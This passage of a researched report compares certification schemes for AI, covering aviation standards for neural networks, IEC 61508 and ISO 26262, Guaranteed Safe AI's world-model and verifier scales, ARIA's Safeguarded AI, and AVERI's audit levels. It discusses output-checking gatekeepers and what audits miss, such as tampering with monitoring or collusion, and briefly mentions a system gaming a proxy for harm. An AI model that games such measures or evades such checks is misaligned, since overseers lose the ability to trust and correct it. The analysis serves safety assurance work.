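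Aviation normally lets designers assign a lower level to an item if an independent item would also have to fail before anything terrible happened. For example, two independent items at level B can be enough where one alone would have to be level A. EASA does not allow such reductions for items within a learned component. Bezzecchi and colleagues take this to mean that a network gets no credit for being only one part of a larger system. A proved monitor can make an aircraft safer, but if they are right, adding one does not let the developer treat the network as less critical.

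EASA has since begun formal rulemaking and has not announced any change to the limit. In November 2025 it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not responded to them by September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that it was due in 2026, but EASA had not published it by September. The terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the whole rulemaking task on the March 2024 concept paper.

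In June 2026, EASA released a draft of its next concept paper for comment (EASA, 2026). It adds Level 3 systems, symbolic AI and *reinforcement learning*, in which a network learns by trial and error. EASA's announcement describes the wider scope but does not mention the limit at levels A and B. The draft may soften the ban on reductions. A blog post about its opening chapters, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports that a system which demonstrably makes flying safer overall could have its required level lowered by one. An EASA board would decide, and the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures. This would be a real departure, because certification has traditionally counted only the harm a system's failure could do, not the accidents the system might prevent.

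Industry is writing its own standard, which EASA and the FAA could both recognise. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has worked on such a document since 2019, under the double name ED-324/ARP6983. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, sets out the plan for the first issue:

- It covers nothing above level C in aircraft. For air traffic systems it goes one level higher than EASA's limit on each scale.
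- It covers only supervised learning, in which the training data has labels, and only networks that stay frozen in service.
- It leaves out information security and human factors.
- A second issue will cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning.

Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B.

The restriction to supervised learning would exclude some neural controllers. The ACAS Xu networks would meet it, because they were trained to imitate a lookup table. The networks that flew the XQ-58A would not, whatever their level, because they learned by trial and error in simulation.

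The first ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026, but its web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Worked examples and other supporting material are due in June 2027.

### The Collins Aerospace network

The FAA started from applications instead of general guidance. Its 2024 roadmap favours using existing certification processes where they work and starting with narrow, less critical uses. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and initial approvals will focus on learned AI. When a project raises a question that the rules do not cover, the FAA and the applicant settle it in a document called an *issue paper*.

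Collins Aerospace used this process for its network that recommends cruising altitudes. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, say the company deliberately chose a low-stakes function. The network is level D because it only advises the pilot. Collins and the FAA could therefore concentrate on what evidence a neural network needs. They agreed on a method of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper that applies to several of its equipment standards. Being a small part of a larger product did not exempt the network from any of the usual requirements.

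This is a real but narrow precedent. The FAA accepted a way of showing compliance for one function, at the level where Dmitriev and colleagues had found that existing objectives were no obstacle. Collins could also check the network's answers against those of the algorithm it replaces. A runway detector has no such reference, and level C adds traceability requirements that did not apply to the Collins network.

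European approvals have come more slowly than the industry expected. EASA has been applying its concept papers to individual certification projects, and Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, thought the first might be for systems that warn pilots when they risk running off the end of the runway, followed by systems that detect other aircraft. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) listed its guidance, rulemaking and research on AI, but no approved product.

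### Industrial and automotive standards

The electronics standard IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, each corresponding to a range of failure rates. A SIL 4 function that operates continuously must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours. DO-178C assigns no failure rate to software. IEC 61508 also rates development techniques at each level, and a developer who omits a "highly recommended" one must justify the decision.

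For road vehicles, ISO 26262 has levels A to D. D is the strictest, the reverse of aviation's order. The level depends on how badly a failure could hurt people, how often the dangerous situation arises, and how easily a driver could control it.

| Standard | What decides the level | Formal proof at the highest level | Learned components at the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book | Features and evidence of the finished product | Required for the design | Not considered |
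| DO-178C with DO-333 | Worst effect of a failure | Allowed in place of some tests and reviews | Not accepted by EASA at first |
| IEC 61508 | Risk reduction needed | Highly recommended | No general rule; advises against AI for fault correction from SIL 2 upwards |
| ISO 26262 with ISO/PAS 8800 | Severity, exposure and controllability | Recommended | No fixed limit; the developer must argue the case |

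IEC 61508's SIL 4 comes closest to the Orange Book's class A1, since a developer needs a good reason to omit formal proof. But the standard's only explicit advice about AI concerns programs that correct faults in a running system, and that advice predates the current use of neural networks.

ISO and IEC addressed this gap in 2024 with a technical report, TR 5469. It sorts AI technology into three classes according to whether anyone knows how to assure it:

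- **Class I:** developers can apply existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that provide the necessary properties.
- **Class III:** nobody knows a sufficient set of methods.

The report separately classifies how a system uses the AI. The AI may make decisions within a safety function, support such a function without making decisions, help engineers only during development, influence the safety function indirectly, or be fully separated from it. The report offers no route for using a class III technology inside a safety function. Fully separated AI needs no special safety requirements.

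The three classes describe how much is known about assuring a technology, so a technology can change class as methods improve. A frozen network with five measured inputs would plausibly be in class II, because verifiers and closed-loop proofs can supply evidence that the older standards do not mention. A pedestrian detector is harder to classify. Someone who trusts statistical evidence and redundant sensors would put it in class II, but someone who demands a specification would choose class III. TR 5469 does not link its classes to SILs, so it does not specify how much evidence a class II network would need at SIL 3 compared with SIL 1.

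TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains only guidance. ISO and IEC planned a successor, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. The requirements are the important addition because an assessor cannot hold a developer to guidance. A related ISO/IEC draft, TS 42119-3, covers formal methods, simulation and other analysis of AI systems as a complement to testing rather than a replacement.

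ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts the automotive standards to AI. It does not sort technology into classes. The developer derives safety requirements for the AI component from those of the vehicle, manages the data through its own life cycle, and presents an assurance argument, a structured case that the remaining risk is acceptable. This approach suits components as varied as a small engine controller and a camera network. But the outcome depends heavily on how strict the assessor is, and two assessors may disagree about the same argument, as evaluators and vendors did about the Orange Book's "named objects".

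ISO 26262 also lets car makers divide a requirement at level D, the strictest level, between independent elements, an option that seems not to be available to aircraft makers under EASA's rule. An engineer can place the full requirement on a simple monitor, which engineers know how to verify, and develop the network under ordinary quality management. The engineer has to show that no single cause can disable both the monitor and the network, which rules out a monitor that relies on the network's own perception.

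### Judging the process or the finished model

EASA and the FAA both have reservations about the ED-324 draft. EASA worries mainly that it will arrive too late for its rulemaking. The FAA's objection goes deeper. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it thinks that the draft concentrates on how developers build a network and too little on the network they deploy. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for six characteristics and show that the deployed system meets them:

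- *Precision:* how closely the outputs match the expected ones in the data.
- *Behaviour:* what the network does inside its operational design domain, and also outside it.
- *Expected error:* a statistical estimate of the error in use.
- *Confidence:* a quantitative assessment of how good each output is.
- *Sensitivity:* how much the output changes when an input changes slightly.
- *Data completeness:* whether the data covers all valid inputs.

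The FAA's case is stronger for neural networks than for conventional software. Reviewers cannot tell by reading a network whether a careful process worked, and repeating the same training run can produce a different network. The records of the two runs would look almost the same, so an evaluator could not tell from them which network was better.

The committee's presentation partly answers this by describing the draft as performance-based and saying that a deployed model is software that is "either correct and qualified" or neither. The draft also requires verification of the trained network. Process evidence is hard to avoid in any case, because a test score means little without records of the data behind it. The FAA accepts this, since its last characteristic concerns the data rather than the network. The two sides therefore differ more in emphasis than in principle. Even so, Bezzecchi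 and colleagues warn that without a common process, applicants would have to certify twice, at a cost that could keep learned components out of aircraft altogether.

The outcome also affects how much a proof helps an applicant. A proof is evidence about the finished network, regardless of who trained it or how. For a controller with a few measured inputs, a verifier can prove limits on behaviour and sensitivity over the whole operating range, which covers two of the FAA's six characteristics more thoroughly than tests could. Under a standard that mainly credits the development process, the same proof would satisfy a few verification objectives, and the developer would still have to meet the rest.

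## Do assurance levels proposed for general-purpose AI require proof at the top?

Guaranteed Safe AI, a graded proposal for general-purpose AI, requires proof at its highest level, but nobody can yet supply such a proof for a system like a chatbot. A graded auditing proposal from the nonprofit institute AVERI requires formal verification only for the software that keeps records of the developer's work. General-purpose systems are harder to verify than neural controllers, partly because they have far more weights. The effects of a chatbot's answer also depend on what people do with it, so a proof that the answer is safe has to cover their actions.

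### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in AI systems that could do great harm. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, for example, and users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They propose relying on three components instead:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
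- A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* provides evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

A closed-loop proof about a neural controller has the same components, with the equations of motion as the world model. But the verifier can check each output instead of analysing the network's weights, and let a plan go ahead only if it finds the plan safe. The AI that wrote the plan can then remain a black box, as it can with a run-time monitor.

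Each component has its own scale, which ranks methods by how much safety they would provide if they worked, so the same number means different things for different components.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Judgements by a pool of people | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned source of causal models, checked against models that people made | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
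| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Tests with randomly varied conditions |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logic in which neural networks define some human concepts | Automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI wrote and people audited | Automated attacks that also use the system's internal states |
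| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything that humans might want, in all contexts | The same, but starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | – | – | Sound bound on the probability of failure, or proof that it is zero |
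| 10 | – | – | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Dalrymple and colleagues say strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. They consider level 9 sufficient for a formal proof because a program of a few hundred lines can check the proof.

These scales grade the evidence. Dalrymple and colleagues use Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which depend on how dangerous a model's capabilities are, to grade how much evidence a system needs. They expect model-based guarantees to become increasingly critical from level 3, where a model substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse. The levels therefore serve a similar purpose to the Yellow Book's risk index.

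### A1 on the same scales

An A1 system would reach only level 3 on the specification scale, because its access rules are hand-written and cover a limited property. The proof that the design obeys those rules would be at level 9, although that proof does not cover the code. The world model is harder to place. The Basic Security Theorem holds whatever the users' programs do, which resembles level 5, but an A1 system still relies on its hardware and can leak information through channels that the model leaves out.

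A1 was achievable largely because enforcing its central rule required little knowledge of the world. The TCB compares two labels without having to predict what an enemy would do with a stolen war plan. Enforcing a rule such as "never give harmful advice" requires predicting what people would do with the advice.

Dalrymple and colleagues give no rule for combining the three levels into one grade, and a high level on one scale can't make up for a low level on another. For example, the proofs about a braking car with a camera use a sound verifier, but the world model they rely on includes a trained image generator, which belongs at level 1.

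### How good does the world model have to be?

Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols, not the physical world. Engineers used a formal tool to check the onboard software of the Perseverance Mars lander, but the guarantee did not cover the landing or a faulty transistor. One analysis attributes about 20 percent of the risk of failure on Mars missions to software, so about 80 percent would remain even if the software were perfect.

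Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are too complicated to model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a system that approves a DNA sequence for synthesis only if the risk of harmful use is below a set bound. Dickson thinks predicting the effects of a new virus would require simulating a human body, with some 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, adds that a world model only moves the problem, because the developer must then convince everyone that it matches reality.

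Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model can be true without being exact. A model that establishes only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees is enough to prove that a part rated for 60 degrees will not overheat. A run-time monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens, and switch to a backup when they diverge. The guarantee can cover a short period if the system must stop at the end of it unless the verifier approves another.

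Short periods help because small doubts about the model accumulate. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that the real system then meets its specification with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.001 and each step takes a second, this falls to 37 percent in under 17 minutes. A year-long guarantee would need a far more reliable model, and somebody would have to justify the value of ε.

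Ammann's reply works well for machines, where engineers already allow for errors in their equations, but it is less convincing for people. A reader commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could produce such a model of human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and proving safety for all of them. But hardly any useful answer will pass if the set includes everything a person might do with a chatbot's answer, and if the set is smaller, the proof does not cover the behaviours left out of it.

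They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, accurate world models must be possible. That may be true, but people might be unable to audit the AI's own model, and they say in the same paper that a world model should ideally be interpretable.

Some of their proposals avoid most of these difficulties by guaranteeing less. A DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make listed pathogens needs a way to compare sequences, but not a simulation of the human body. It would not stop someone from making a new pathogen that is not on the list.

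### Specifying harm

Dickson also objects that it is unclear what a specification against misinformation should forbid, because a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept much of this. "Harm" has disputed borderline cases, and whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the world. A rule against advice that the AI *believes* to be harmful would not depend on those facts, but the verifier would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network. Developers could also measure something that usually accompanies harm, but a capable system may find ways to score well on that measure while still doing harm.

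They suggest partial remedies, such as existing research on formal definitions of harm, rules that are stricter than necessary, and AI systems that propose and criticise specifications. They also point out that most other approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the AI should do, which is a fair reply to anyone who thinks ordinary training avoids the problem. But a rough measure can be useful for training and still be a poor basis for a certificate, as System Z showed for the definition of a secure state.

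### Proofs about the network itself

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far beyond what verifiers can usefully analyse. This objection doesn't apply to checking a model's outputs, but researchers have also looked for ways to prove properties of the network itself.

One way to get a proof is to replace the network with ordinary code. Tegmark's *Provably Safe AI* describes an automated method that worked out the algorithm inside a trained network and wrote it in Python. The researchers then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example, but argues from it that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as selling drugs without them is. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit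 software will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best.

Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, kept the network and used an explanation of how it works to shorten the proof. They studied transformers, the type of network behind current language models, but theirs had a single layer and a simple task, finding the largest of K numbers. The verifier uses the weights and the explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy.

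Suppose K is 4 and each number is between 0 and 63. Finding the network's exact accuracy by running it on every input would take 64⁴, or nearly 17 million, runs. If researchers discover that the network finds the largest number by giving it the most weight, the verifier could instead bound how much each smaller number can interfere with each larger one, which takes about 2,000 comparisons. The guaranteed accuracy may be lower than the real accuracy, because the verifier must assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out.

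Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that better understanding of a model makes proofs shorter. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adds that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds, so researchers can use the bounds to judge an explanation.

The main obstacle was errors with no pattern. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small terms, each independently either 0.01 or −0.01. They mostly cancel, so their total is usually within 0.2 of zero, but a proof has to allow for a total as large as 1. Gross and colleagues suggest a guarantee for typical cases instead, but this would give up the worst-case certainty that makes a proof valuable.

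Their transformers also lack components that ordinary language models have, and the guarantee covers only average accuracy on a task where the right answer is obvious. A proof that a language model is safe would have to cover a much larger network and a much harder specification.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple also launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme's aim in 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

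In November 2025 the programme cancelled the part meant to develop specialised AI systems to use its tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models had improved faster than he expected and would probably gain the necessary abilities anyway. The programme then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned mainly to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, progress had disproved the assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

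Ammann now directs the programme and published a revised plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann reports that £18 million has moved to tools that help AI agents produce and check formal proofs, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

The programme therefore now focuses on using AI to verify software, and much less on guaranteeing what AI does. Proof is more promising for software. Ammann cites an earlier programme of the US agency DARPA, in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. As AI writes more of the proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to audit.

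Some work on AI systems continues. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists an active project at Oxford on the formal certification of AI agents, and Ammann still hopes to certify controllers together with their monitors and backups. The programme ends in late 2027. ARIA changed course because of the speed of AI progress and the lack of international agreement, so its decision is not evidence that the original guarantees are impossible, although there will be fewer tests of whether they are possible.

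### AVERI's AI Assurance Levels

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded AVERI, which advocates independent safety audits of the leading AI companies (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in the audit's conclusions. The dates in the table are the paper's estimates from January 2026, and those for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assume large investments soon.

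| Level | Duration | Access | What an audit can detect | What it can miss | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some internal workings of the model; samples of training logs; staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
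| AAL-3 | Years | All models, training data and relevant internal messages | Most concealment; large hidden training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of this, plus inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including quite small hidden runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Perhaps late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for leading AI systems in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They estimate very roughly that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year.

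No level requires a proof about how a model behaves. At AAL-3 the records may include "proof of training", but this is cryptographic evidence of how the developer produced the model. At AAL-4, formal verification applies to the tools that record where models and data came from. These tools are conventional software, so engineers can write a specification for them. AAL-4 also calls for several independent audit teams, rewards for whistleblowers, and the destruction of sample chips to look for tampering.

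Brundage and colleagues set these requirements to guard against a developer who deceives the auditor. They want AAL-4 to be strong enough to verify an agreement between the United States and China. The nearest equivalent in the Orange Book is its suggestion that cleared staff develop systems beyond A1.

They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one product can mislead. A company may run an internal version of its public chatbot with fewer safeguards, or a thief may steal the weights and run the model without safeguards. The public chatbot's behaviour can also change when the company gives it a new tool or relaxes a filter, even if the weights stay the same. At AAL-2, auditors therefore check that the model they tested is the one in service, much as A1 customers could check their copy against the master. At AAL-3, a certificate automatically becomes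 invalid after a material change.

A high AAL does not mean that a system is safe. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor. Even a favourable AAL-4 audit could show that a developer ran every agreed test honestly without showing that the tests would have revealed dangerous behaviour. In discussing AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that current alignment methods may have unknown weaknesses, and better access to records would not necessarily reveal them.

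### Certificates without levels

Anisetti and colleagues adapt conventional certification to machine learning without using assurance levels. Each certificate specifies a property, what has that property, and how an accredited laboratory collects the evidence. This resembles a Common Criteria security target, which also lets the vendor choose what to claim. A developer can receive separate certificates for the training data, the training process and the finished model, or one certificate that combines them.

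Properties such as robustness have no agreed definition in machine learning, so Anisetti and colleagues include the test in the definition. A claim of robustness must specify how evaluators will alter the inputs. Two laboratories should then get similar results, but the certificate covers only that kind of attack. Their certification scheme uses evidence from tests and inspections. They mention *abstract interpretation*, a formal method that bounds everything a program might do, only as a possible later addition.

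### Grading the product, the evidence or the access

The schemes use similar words for different things. An Orange Book class describes a product, while an AAL describes an investigation of a company.

| Scheme | What it grades | Formal proof at the top | Top level feasible for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book | A product's features and evidence together | Of the design | No, because a network has no readable design |
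| Guaranteed Safe AI | The world model, specification and verifier separately | Of the system's behaviour, according to the world model | Not yet, except for narrow properties |
| AVERI's AALs | The auditor's access and ability to detect deception | Only of record-keeping tools | Not yet |
| Anisetti and colleagues | Nothing; each property passes or fails | None | No top level |

A regulator could combine proofs with audits, since they address different weaknesses. A gatekeeper that verifies every output offers no protection against a copy of the AI that the developer runs without it. The reference monitor has the same requirement that no access bypass the check, and at an AI company only an auditor with wide access could confirm that this requirement is met. The auditor could rely on the proof for outputs that no test had covered, if the world model and the specification were good enough.
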